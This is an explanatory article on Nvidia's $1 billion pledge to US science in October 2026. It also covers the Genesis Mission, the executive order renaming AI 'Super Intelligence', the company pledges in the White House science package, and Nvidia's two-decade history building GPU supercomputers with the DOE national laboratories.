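# Nvidia's $1 billion commitment to US science (October 2026)

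## What Nvidia announced on 8 October 2026

On 8 October 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose chips run much of the world's artificial intelligence (AI), announced commitments to US science that it values at $1 billion over five years. It made the announcement at "Science: A New Golden Age", a summit in Washington. Nvidia said it would support university research, fund quantum computing in the United States and back cloud providers that serve government needs. It linked the pledge to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research.

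Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel and so suits both AI and scientific simulation. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, credits Nvidia with inventing the first GPU in 1999, and in January 2026 IEEE awarded its Medal of Honor to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive. The early market for GPUs was computer games, but AI later made the company very large. In October 2025 it became the first firm with a market value above $5 trillion. In a handout on its American operations, Nvidia now describes itself as a "full-stack AI infrastructure and platform company", which roughly means that it supplies whole computing systems and their software as well as chips. This matters for the pledge because an offer of "compute", the industry's word for computing power, could take any of these forms.

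### The summit

The White House hosted the event, according to the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社) in *英伟达承诺5年投入10亿美元助力美国“超级智能”，深度参与“创世纪计划* (2026). Government officials, industry leaders and scientists met to discuss how the state and private companies might work together on research. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) lists the same groups of guests.

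The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) used the occasion to announce an expansion of the Genesis Mission. The expansion included Phase II awards, the larger second-stage grants that the Department of Energy (DOE) gives to selected project teams. Nvidia, which calls itself a leading industry partner of the programme, is collaborating on several of these projects, in quantum computing, fusion, accelerator design and microelectronics. *英伟达拟5年投入10亿美元，推动美国“超级智能”科研，布局量子计算、医疗和能源安全*, by 杨 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the collaborations as a second announcement that Nvidia made at the same time as the $1 billion pledge. That suggests they are additional to the pledge, but the coverage does not make clear whether Nvidia counts its work on them toward the total.

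President Donald Trump also presented two kinds of national medal at the summit, according to the White House's *President Trump Presents National Medals of Science* (2026). The National Medal of Science honours contributions to knowledge, and the National Medal of Technology and Innovation honours work that promotes technology for the country's economic, environmental and social well-being. Joe Biden drew this distinction at an earlier ceremony, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden at National Medal of Science* (2023). Nvidia therefore chose an event where the government was already celebrating science and industry together, and took up that theme in its own statement.

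### The wording of the pledge

Of the three uses, 杨's version describes the one for universities most concretely. Nvidia would help American higher-education research institutions get access to computing power and what it calls super intelligence infrastructure. This seems more like access to machines than a conventional research grant, which a professor could spend on salaries or laboratory equipment.

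The second use is investment in American leadership in quantum computing. Quantum computers store and process information in the quantum states of physical systems such as atoms or superconducting circuits, and their builders hope they will do certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot finish in a reasonable time. The third use is support for cloud providers' work serving the needs of the US government. Cloud providers are companies that rent out computing over the internet, so the immediate recipients are businesses. Scientists might benefit indirectly if the government work is research, but the reported wording does not require it to be.

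Nvidia did not say how the $1 billion would be split between the three. Constantin pointed this out on the day of the announcement, and a day later Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, observed that the company had not itemised the sum. Nvidia's statements are consistent with universities getting most of the money or only a small part of it.

Nvidia also named quantum computing, healthcare and energy security as fields it wants to strengthen. These are probably examples, since dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Commits $1 Bln To Advance U.S. Science Over Five Years* (2026) introduces them with the phrase "areas including". Quantum computing is also one of the listed uses of the money, but healthcare and energy security are not, so they would presumably have to draw on the money for universities or for cloud providers.

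In his statement, Huang credits Trump's Genesis Mission with launching "a new golden age of American discovery", echoing the summit's title, and describes Nvidia as "putting advanced Super Intelligence in the hands of America's scientists". He lists slightly different fields, saying he hopes to speed up breakthroughs in medicine, energy and materials. He says this is how the country turns leadership in science into leadership in industry, and innovation into jobs.

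Huang calls the pledge "a $1 billion investment", while the phrase in the dpa-AFX report is "commitments valued at $1 billion". "Investment" suggests money, but a commitment with a stated value could equally be an in-kind contribution, which is a gift of goods or services, usually valued by the giver. In computing, such gifts are often compute credits, which are vouchers for time on a provider's computers, stated in dollars but usable only there. A university that receives $1 million in credits can use them to run a large simulation but not to pay a graduate student. Without an itemised account, nobody outside the company can say how much of the pledge is cash.

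Reports differ on whether the $1 billion is meant partly for the national laboratories, the research laboratories that DOE funds, among them Argonne, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Fermilab. Lilly lists national laboratory infrastructure among the aims of the money, but the three uses that Constantin and 杨 report do not include it. Nvidia has worked with the laboratories for more than two decades and emphasized that history in its announcement, so Lilly may have counted the existing partnership as part of the new promise. It seems safer to treat the laboratories as background to the pledge, with any benefit to them coming through one of the three stated uses.

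Nvidia also invited members of the scientific community to work with it, using its computing and its "super intelligence infrastructure". Constantin and 财联社 both describe this as collaboration, so a scientist who accepts would seem to be entering a joint project with the company rather than using a public facility open to anyone with a good proposal.

### What "super intelligence" means here

Nvidia's pledge is a $1 billion commitment to US science, not a plan to build machines that outthink people. The phrase "advanced Super Intelligence" in Huang's statement could easily suggest such a plan because official vocabulary has recently changed.

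In the AI industry, "superintelligence", typically one word, refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes one technology executive, Guy Zidkia of mylo AI, who defines it as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026 to outlaw such systems, sets a lower threshold. It covers AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

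An earlier Nvidia deal involved "superintelligence" in this older sense. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a partnership to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia intending to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were installed. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Says It Will Invest up to $100B in OpenAI* (2025) describes the purpose as training OpenAI's models in pursuit of superintelligence, a goal the two companies hoped to reach. A year later, in the science pledge, Huang used almost the same word for something Nvidia could already give a chemist.

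Between the two, Trump campaigned to rename AI. In a September 2026 speech to the UN General Assembly, he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on the social network Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A week before the plan took effect, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described it as an attempt to rebrand AI with a term of art already in use.

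On 29 September Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It is Executive Order 14434, according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). Executive departments and agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official letters, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. The rule does not apply to statutes, and Stanciuc notes that older rules, contracts and grants are also exempt.

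The order does not change the legal definition. The federal government now uses "Super Intelligence" for whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The definition has no threshold of ability, so it covers a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand for electricity and, on the face of it, one that recommends films.

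The White House argues from ability only in its reasons for the change. In the passage of the order that Giella quotes, it says that today's leading systems far exceed what people had in mind when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used, and that they do much more than imitate or automate parts of human thought. That may well be true of the best current models, but it doesn't affect what the new term covers, since even the weakest system that counted as AI on 28 September counted as SI two days later.

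Huang's sentence therefore means the same thing with "AI" put back in, namely that Nvidia is putting advanced AI in the hands of American scientists. Some of the research the pledge supports could conceivably contribute to more capable AI, as much work in computing does. But none of the three stated uses is to create a system that surpasses human minds.

The order binds agencies, not Nvidia, but the company had reasons to go along. Stanciuc saw the signatures of Huang and five other technology leaders in the document that Trump posted online with the order. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the executives signed a separate accord, not the order itself. Giella notes that Trump has since called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". 财联社 observed in its report on the pledge that Nvidia and other large technology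 companies increasingly say "super intelligence" instead of AI, in line with the administration's preference.

Usage remains uneven. DOE, which leads the Genesis Mission, announced a group of awards meant to advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science, but Giella found that half of the 12 Office of Science projects in the announcement had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state's agencies to keep the old term. Spelling helps somewhat in identifying the official term, which is two capitalised words, but it is unreliable. Lilly printed Huang's phrase in lower case, and 财联社's report is in Chinese, which has neither capitals nor spaces between words. Readers usually have to judge the meaning from context. Since October 2026, the term has probably just meant AI when used in documents from federal agencies or from companies addressing them.

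The legal definition may still change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of OSTP, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. No news of a proposal seems to have emerged by 6 December, and Congress would have to vote on any change to the statute. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, has predicted that Congress will reserve "super intelligence" for systems that meet, or nearly meet, the older and much higher standard.

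## The Genesis Mission and the White House science package

The Genesis Mission, the programme to which Nvidia linked its pledge, began on 24 November 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14363. The order made the energy secretary, Chris Wright, responsible for building a national computing platform for research with AI. It gave Kratsios, the president's science adviser, general leadership and the job of bringing in other agencies. According to the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump opened the order by comparing the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs and from which DOE and its laboratories descend.

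DOE wants the programme to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. This seems hard to check, since scientists have no agreed measure of their own productivity. In October 2026, DOE launched an initiative in metascience, or research on how research works, to advance the goal, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

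### What the order required of DOE

The federal government already owns what the order calls the world's largest collection of scientific datasets, built through decades of public spending. The order directs DOE to use these datasets to train scientific foundation models, large AI models that researchers can adapt to many tasks in a field. DOE is also to create AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to test hypotheses and automate parts of a research project.

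Within 60 days, Wright had to list at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Within 90 days he had to identify the computing the government could use, including through companies, and within 120 days he had to choose the first datasets and models. He had 240 days to review robotic laboratories. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, he was to try to show the platform working on at least one of the challenges.

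The order provided no new money and applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so DOE could spend only what Congress had given it. But Trump told the department to find outside partners with advanced AI, data or computing. For these partnerships, DOE had to write standard agreements, rules on who owns inventions, and security checks for outsiders who use federal data. Company contributions were therefore part of the design from the beginning, and DOE had good reason to want them because it had an ambitious platform to build and no new budget.

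Wright must also report to the president every year on the platform, the research it produces and what the partnerships with companies have achieved. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. The order does not require Wright to publish it.

### The shared platform

The order names the system the American Science and Security Platform. It is a set of connected services that includes DOE's supercomputers (Nvidia is building some of the newest), secure cloud computing, AI models, simulation software and datasets. The order also lists tools for AI-directed experiments.

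DOE began funding the platform within weeks, announcing $320 million in December 2025 for AI projects, largely at the national laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported. Two of the projects form the core of the system. The American Science Cloud hosts AI models and scientific data and distributes them to researchers, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Four laboratories shared $40 million for it. The Transformational AI Models Consortium builds the models, with $30 million going to Argonne. Zhang describes its aim as self-improving models that work across several scientific and engineering fields.

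The design of new materials, one of the programme's later challenges, shows how the parts should fit together. A model trained on DOE's data predicts that a compound will have a useful property. A laboratory makes the compound and measures it, and the result goes back into the model to improve its next prediction. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) calls this "closed-loop experimentation". The loop depends as much on good data and on laboratories that can make and test materials quickly as it does on computing.

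### How the companies came in

On 18 December 2025 DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. These documents record an intention to work together and usually don't bind either side to spend anything. The signatories had either answered a DOE request for information or already had projects with the department and its laboratories. They included Nvidia, its rival chipmakers AMD and Intel, the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle. According to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), anything they produce for the Genesis Mission will be "architecture-agnostic", presumably meaning it should not depend on one maker's hardware.

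Nvidia says that when it joined, it offered DOE its services to integrate a discovery platform for government, industry and universities. That is a larger role than selling chips because the integrator has a say in how the system's parts connect.

A more permanent arrangement followed in February 2026, when DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies supply tools and computing. By July its members included all 17 national laboratories, five sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons) and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. The Department of Energy (2026) put the partners' commitments at more than $800 million, including computing and credits, access to AI models, cloud services, scientific expertise and some direct funding. DOE gave only a combined total, so it is unclear how much was cash,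 as is also the case with Nvidia's pledge.

### From one department to more than fifteen agencies

DOE's original list had grown to 26 challenges by February 2026. On 22 July Kratsios announced that more than 15 federal agencies would join the programme, with over $5 billion in federal commitments and a new set of challenges. The White House listed 18 of these, and most combine one agency's data with DOE's computers. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, will train models to detect disease earlier, using its health records, genetic data from its Million Veteran Program and DOE's supercomputers. NASA has more than 150 petabytes of observations from telescopes and spacecraft for AI to search. Some of the work is military, including faster design and testing of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons.

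UIDP's *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), which puts "commitments" in quotation marks, describes the $5 billion as a mixture of research awards, future funding opportunities, datasets and facilities across 20 agencies, so it is not a new fund of that size. Skinner (2026) lists part of it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, announced $400 million over four years for 20 laboratories that scientists can run remotely with AI. It also announced $83 million for data centres and related planning grants, and a $100 million call for proposals to develop datasets. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in 2027.

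Those items come to roughly $2.1 billion, and DOE's call for projects adds $293 million. Together they make up less than half of the headline figure, and more than half of that total is military money for a fiscal year that had not yet begun. The rest may well be in agencies that Skinner does not break down, but the headline figure is a poor guide to how much a scientist could apply for. On the day of the announcement, Kratsios told Congress that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

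Some coverage also wrongly linked the $5 billion to DOE's first 278 projects. Skinner wrote that they would share up to that amount, and a summary of the article by Stan (2026), *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, also divides the sum among them. The projects came from the $293 million call. If they shared all of that money, they would receive an average of just over $1 million each.

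### How a project moves through the two phases

Teams apply with a plan for what DOE calls an AI-enabled scientific workflow, a research procedure in which AI does some of the steps. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) explains that large teams had to include an industry partner and that DOE encouraged small teams to find one. *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a 2 December Nvidia blog post saying that the first year's projects came from more than 5,000 proposals. That means fewer than 6% succeeded. In the same post, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the programme, called it the largest response in the department's history.

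Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects chosen in July, national laboratories lead 87, and companies lead only 19. But 157 companies take part, more than the 142 universities. The rule on partners probably explains much of the companies' participation. It also means that many academics who joined the programme had a company as a partner from the start.

DOE negotiates with each selected team before awarding any money and can cancel for any reason during the negotiations, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). A team that completes negotiations receives its award and access to the platform, including supercomputers, agent software and models that industry partners provide. It then has to develop its procedure and demonstrate that it works. Phase II funds a larger version. In October DOE announced 12 Phase II awards worth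 $159 million, an average of about $13 million, and Gil said that these teams had already shown what AI could do when combined with scientific expertise, data and computing.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads one of the 12. It is building SPARC, a machine meant to demonstrate fusion, the process that powers the sun. Its team will make a digital twin of SPARC, a computer model that engineers update with measurements from the real machine. Operators could then test a setting on the model before using it on the machine. A sensible first phase for a project like this would be to show that AI can reproduce one aspect of the machine's behaviour accurately and quickly. The second would extend the model to the whole machine and use it to plan operations.

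However, the SPARC team does not seem to have moved up from the July list. DOE announced 278 projects in July, then 12 in Phase II and another six in Phase I in October, and gives a first-year total of 297. Those numbers add up to 296, which leaves one project unexplained, but if the 12 had been July projects moving up, the total would have been only 284. Apparently DOE let teams with earlier results enter at Phase II. Teams should ordinarily progress from a small award to a large one, but judging by the count, no July team seems to have done so by October.

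Nvidia said it was collaborating on several of the Phase II projects, and 财联社 gives the fields but not the projects' names. Each field has a close match in the list in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026):

- Fusion: the digital twin of SPARC.
- Microelectronics: AXESS, in which Fermilab will use AI to design chips that survive radiation, extreme cold and the conditions of space.
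- Accelerator design: MOAT-Core, in which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop a shared AI system to design and run particle accelerators.
- Quantum computing: ASQC, in which Harvard University will combine AI with quantum hardware to work on error correction.

These four are the most likely candidates, but the only evidence for the match is their subject matter. "Accelerator" can also mean a chip such as a GPU, though a particle accelerator fits the list better. Other Phase II teams will work on enzymes, geothermal reservoirs and rare-earth extraction, which Nvidia did not mention.

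### What the "more than $6 billion" contains

The Phase II awards were a small part of the package the administration announced on 8 October (White House, 2026, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century*). Kratsios called it the most transformative day for American science since the reorganisation after the Second World War. The headline figure of more than $6 billion includes commitments from companies, universities and philanthropies as well as federal agencies (Edwards, 2026, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*).

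The White House did not show how the items add up, so the table below is a reconstruction from the amounts in Edwards, DOE and IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026).

| Item | Amount | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools and compute credits | $2.4 billion | Eleven companies |
| Virtual biology | $1.8 billion | National Institutes of Health (NIH), DOE and Biohub |
| Computing and training in Georgia | $1 billion | Universities, industry and the state |
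| Instruments and space for X-Labs teams | Over $310 million | Industry and philanthropy |
| Quantum computing competition | $215 million | DOE |
| Phase II awards | $159 million | DOE |
| Genesis Mission Fellowship | $100 million | DOE |
| Scientific instruments and autonomous laboratories | Over $100 million | NSF and DOE |
| Early-career awards | $96 million | DOE |

These come to about $6.2 billion. Without the Phase II and early-career awards the total is about $5.9 billion, so the White House may have counted them, or it may have relied on other figures being given as "over" a certain amount. The headline total is plausible either way, but it adds together very different things, such as federal grants, a state's investment in its universities and compute credits. The periods also differ. Nvidia's pledge runs for five years, so comparing the package with one year's federal research budget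 would overstate its size.

Most of the package is not federal money. The companies, Georgia and the backers of X-Labs account for about $3.7 billion, or 60%. The items that clearly come from federal agencies total about $670 million, less than Nvidia's pledge at its stated value. The remaining $1.8 billion is for virtual biology and is shared between Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, and the two agencies, but the coverage does not divide the sum between them. Even if the agencies were paying for all of it, the federal share of the package would be about 40%.

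The virtual biology project aims to build computer models of cells and biological systems to predict how a disease develops or how the body responds to a treatment. The White House had already announced "Predicting living systems" as one of its challenges in July, when NIH also started its Bio Genesis Mission, so some of the $1.8 billion was probably committed before the summit, and part of it may already be included in July's $5 billion. In its *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission*, NIH acknowledged that promises of faster discovery through AI are not new and that scepticism is warranted.

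### The quantum competition and the fellowships

DOE's $215 million competition is for fault-tolerant quantum computers that can solve problems scientists care about. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make errors far more often than ordinary chips do. Engineers can spread the information in one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones, so that the machine detects and corrects errors as it runs. A computer is fault-tolerant if it does this well enough to finish a long calculation. DOE also chose eight priority applications to guide builders toward useful problems, not just larger machines.

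This part of the federal package is closest to the second use of Nvidia's pledge, investment in American quantum computing. The federal program and Nvidia's investment could easily support the same teams, but neither DOE nor Nvidia seems to have said that they will.

The $100 million fellowship will support accelerated doctoral programmes that combine AI with science or engineering. The executive order had asked for such fellowships a year earlier. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) lists the fellowship together with early-career awards for 67 scientists, 48 at universities and 19 at national laboratories. The early-career programme is much older than the Genesis Mission, and DOE would very likely have made awards in 2026 even without the summit.

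These two items are modest, but they pay for staff, and a laboratory that receives a lot of free computing still needs people who know how to use it.

### The university computing hubs

Three groups of universities are pooling their access to computing. In Georgia, universities, companies and the state government committed $1 billion to scientific computing and to training for students and faculty. More than 14 universities in ten states formed the Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium, which will develop and share machines for research. Five universities in North and South Carolina set up their own hub. Edwards and IANS give dollar amounts only for Georgia.

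A modern AI cluster is expensive and quickly goes out of date, and a single university may not keep it busy all year. Sharing one through a hub spreads the cost and lets smaller colleges use machines they could never afford. Deciding whose work runs first tends to be the hard part of running any shared facility.

The hubs would be natural recipients of computing access for universities, the first use of Nvidia's pledge, but there is no published link between the hubs and the pledge. The industry share of Georgia's $1 billion is also unclear. If Nvidia is among the companies there, the same contribution could be counted twice in the $6 billion.

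### The eleven company pledges

Nvidia's $1 billion is part of the largest item in the package. The White House describes all eleven pledges as AI tools for science and compute credits that the companies give to the Genesis Mission Consortium.

| Company | Pledge | Share of total | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 42% | Over five years, for universities, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve government needs |
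| AMD | $500 million | 21% | Tools and credits |
| OpenAI | $200 million | 8% | Tools and credits |
| Anthropic | $150 million | 6% | Tools and credits |
| Google | $150 million | 6% | Tools and credits |
| AMP | $100 million | 4% | Tools and credits |
| Emerald AI | $100 million | 4% | Tools and credits |
| Amazon Web Services | $50 million | 2% | "Up to" this amount, in cloud credits |
| Armada | $50 million | 2% | Tools and credits |
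| Crusoe | $50 million | 2% | Tools and credits |
| Micron | $50 million | 2% | Tools and credits |

The amounts add up to exactly $2.4 billion. This total assumes that every company delivers in full. In its announcement, which Edwards links to, Amazon promises up to $50 million in credits. If researchers claim only half of that, they will receive $25 million and Amazon will still have kept its promise.

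Nvidia and AMD, which both make GPUs, account for more than 60% of the total. Seven of the eleven companies, all except AMP, Emerald AI, Crusoe and Micron, had signed memorandums with DOE in December 2025. The other 17 of the 24 original signatories, including Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, are missing from October's list. Some of them may have contributed to the $800 million that DOE announced in July. Wilkinson writes that companies are putting "more money" into the programme, which suggests that the $2.4 billion is in addition to the earlier sum, but the published totals don't show whether the two overlap.

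The White House and Nvidia also describe Nvidia's pledge differently. The White House counts the full $1 billion as tools and credits for the consortium. Nvidia gives three broader uses, and it is not obvious that all of them would go through a body that DOE created for its own programme. The White House may have applied one label to eleven different offers. If its description is accurate, however, little or none of the $1 billion is cash.

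## Nvidia's two decades in the US national laboratories

According to Constantin, Nvidia says it has worked with the national laboratories for more than two decades, which would mean since October 2006 or earlier. The claim is true if it includes laboratories that only bought Nvidia's graphics cards. Joint work on a major machine is easier to document from 2009 onward.

### From pictures to calculations

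The laboratories first wanted Nvidia's chips to draw images of simulation results. A simulation of an explosion produces far more numbers than anyone can read, so scientists turn them into images, which in the 1990s generally required expensive specialist computers. In *Scalable Rendering on PC Clusters* (2001), Brian Wylie and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories described a cheaper method that used a cluster of ordinary PCs with Nvidia's gaming cards. Each PC drew its own share of the data, and the cluster merged the results into one picture. The laboratories may well have had Nvidia cards before this, but 2001 is early enough to support the company's claim.

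Some researchers then tried using the cards for calculation. In 2004 Patrick McCormick and colleagues at Los Alamos presented Scout, a programming language that let scientists both analyse and draw data on the graphics chip. In 2007 Dominik Göddeke, McCormick and others published tests on a cluster of up to 160 computers with added GPUs. They ran a standard engineering method that divides an object into many small pieces and solves equations for each. Even cheap, outdated GPUs made the cluster faster and more power-efficient.

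The laboratories were still customers experimenting with a product meant for something else, and Nvidia was not yet a partner in the usual sense. That changed in autumn 2009, when Nvidia unveiled a chip design called Fermi and Oak Ridge announced plans for a supercomputer that would use it.

### Why simulation moved to GPUs

For decades, laboratories could count on ordinary processors (CPUs) to get faster. Each generation had smaller transistors that switched more quickly, and a chip of a given size used about the same power as before. Around 2004, smaller transistors stopped needing proportionately less power, so running them faster would have overheated the chip. Manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. A laboratory could still build a bigger machine by buying more chips, but its electricity bill grew almost as fast as its computing power.

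GPUs offered a way around this. A CPU uses much of its chip area to finish one sequence of instructions quickly, for example by predicting which instruction comes next. A GPU has far more arithmetic units and much simpler controls, so it does more calculations per watt when it can apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Many simulations suit GPUs because they apply the same equations to millions of points in a fluid or atoms in a metal.

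The early chips had serious drawbacks for science. Programmers had to write their calculations as graphics operations until 2007, when Nvidia's CUDA software made this unnecessary. The chips also lacked memory that corrects its own errors. A wrong bit may briefly discolour a pixel in a game, but it can ruin a simulation that runs for a week. Most simulations also need double-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in 64 bits, to stop rounding errors from building up, and the early chips did this slowly or not at all. Fermi added error correction and much faster double precision, which is probably why Oak Ridge was ready to plan a large machine around it.

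Los Alamos had taken this kind of risk before Oak Ridge. Its Roadrunner computer, built by IBM, combined ordinary processors with a version of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3. In 2008 it became the first computer to pass one petaflop, a million billion calculations per second, on the standard speed test.

### One code through the change

Oak Ridge's LSMS code is an example of what the move involved. It calculates the properties of metals and magnets from quantum mechanics. For each atom, it inverts a large matrix of complex numbers to work out how electrons scatter off nearby atoms. It repeats this at many energies, updates its estimate of where the electrons are, and starts again until the answer stops changing. A related version, WL-LSMS, also tries many arrangements of the atoms' magnetic directions to calculate how a magnet behaves as it warms.

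Almost all the running time goes into the matrix inversions, which are repetitive arithmetic that a GPU does well. Markus Eisenbach and colleagues rewrote this part so that the GPU could invert the matrices in blocks while keeping the data in its own memory. Moving data between a CPU and a GPU is slow and can use up the time the GPU saves. On Titan, the machine that Oak Ridge eventually built, their code ran 8.6 times as fast as the CPU-only version.

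Oak Ridge also found that a WL-LSMS run used about 25,700 kilowatt-hours of electricity on CPUs alone and 3,500 with the GPUs, or 7.3 times less. The machine therefore drew roughly 18% more power while the GPUs were working, but for a much shorter time.

The 8.6 somewhat overstates the benefit of GPUs, though. Each Titan node (one of the computers in the machine) had one CPU and one GPU, so the CPU-only run left half the processors idle. A laboratory that didn't want GPUs would have bought a second CPU for each node. Oak Ridge compared the two designs in early tests and found that WL-LSMS ran 3.8 times as fast with GPUs. The molecular simulator LAMMPS ran 7.4 times as fast, partly because it used less precise arithmetic. The speedup was 2.2 times for the combustion code S3D and an estimated 1.8 times for a climate model.

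Oak Ridge estimated that rewriting each code took one to three person-years of work by staff from the laboratory, Nvidia and the computer maker Cray. Some rewritten codes also ran much faster on CPUs alone, in one case twice as fast, so part of the benefit came from better programming, which a laboratory could have done without buying GPUs.

### The main machines

| Machine | Laboratory | In use | Nvidia GPUs | Main contractor | Purpose |
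|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Oak Ridge | 2012–2019 | 18,688 | Cray | Open science |
| Summit | Oak Ridge | 2018–2024 | 27,648 | IBM | Open science and AI |
| Sierra | Lawrence Livermore | From 2018 | 17,280 | IBM | Nuclear weapons |
| Perlmutter | Lawrence Berkeley | From 2021 | 7,168 | Cray, now part of HPE | Open science |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Originally due in 2026 | Not announced | Dell | Open science and AI |
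| Equinox | Argonne | Due in the first half of 2026 | 10,000 | Oracle and Nvidia, as partners | AI for science |
| Solstice | Argonne | No date announced | 100,000 | Oracle and Nvidia, as partners | AI for science |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Expected in 2027–2028 | Not announced | HPE | Classified security work |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Expected in 2027–2028 | Not announced | HPE | Open science and AI |

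Titan replaced Jaguar, a CPU-only machine at Oak Ridge, and used the same cabinets. Titan's peak speed was about ten times Jaguar's, but it needed only a little more electricity. Its GPUs supplied around 90% of that speed, and its CPUs came from AMD, already Nvidia's main rival in graphics. In November 2012 Titan took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest known supercomputers.

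Titan cost about $97 million, and Cray, not Nvidia, held the contract. The organisation that runs a laboratory for DOE usually hires a company to build the whole machine, and that company buys chips from Nvidia. Public contract values therefore overstate what Nvidia earned, because they also cover cabinets, networks, storage and other companies' processors.

Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore bought their next generation of supercomputers together. In November 2014 DOE announced $325 million for Summit and Sierra, which IBM would build with its own CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Summit had six GPUs in each node and Sierra had four. Sierra mainly simulated nuclear weapons, because the United States has not tested one since 1992 and needs other evidence that its ageing stockpile still works.

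With Summit, AI also became a major reason to buy Nvidia hardware. Summit's GPUs had new circuits for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. In 2018 an Oak Ridge team used these circuits to run a genetics calculation at 1.88 billion billion operations per second. The code was not a neural network, so the circuits were evidently useful for more than AI.

Perlmutter followed at Berkeley in 2021, under a $146 million contract that DOE had announced with Cray in 2018. One of its first jobs was to process observations for a three-dimensional map of the universe. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, which owns Perlmutter, serves thousands of researchers with many different codes, so the move to GPUs was harder there than at a centre that could choose a few large projects and help each to adapt.

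### DOE's development contracts

DOE also shared the cost of chip makers' research. It wanted an exascale computer, able to do a billion billion double-precision calculations per second, but enlarging the machines of 2012 would have taken far too much electricity. The market for supercomputers was too small to give companies enough reason to solve this problem on their own.

| Programme | Began | DOE funding | Nvidia's part |
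|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward | 2012 | About $62 million | About $12 million over two years |
| DesignForward | 2013 | About $25 million | One of five companies |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | About $100 million | One of five companies |
| PathForward | 2017 | $258 million over three years | One of six companies |

FastForward covered processors, memory and storage, and DesignForward mostly covered the networks that connect processors. PathForward was meant to get technologies ready for the first exascale machines. Its six companies had to pay at least 40% of the cost, which brought the total to at least $430 million.

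This public funding for Nvidia's research is unlikely to explain the company's success. Nvidia was spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development in 2012, and FastForward added well under 1% to that. DOE also funded Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel, which took part in all four programmes, and it wanted several possible suppliers when it came to buy.

### The exascale machines went to AMD and Intel

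In the next round of purchases Nvidia won none of the three largest machines.

- Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has more than 37,000 AMD GPUs. In May 2022 it became the first computer to pass one exaflop on the TOP500's test. DOE had valued the contract with Cray at more than $600 million.
- Aurora, at Argonne, has 63,744 Intel GPUs. It passed one exaflop in May 2024 and opened to researchers in January 2025.
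- El Capitan, at Livermore, has 44,544 AMD chips that combine a CPU and a GPU. It took first place in November 2024 with 1.74 exaflops, and its main job is nuclear weapons, as Sierra's was.

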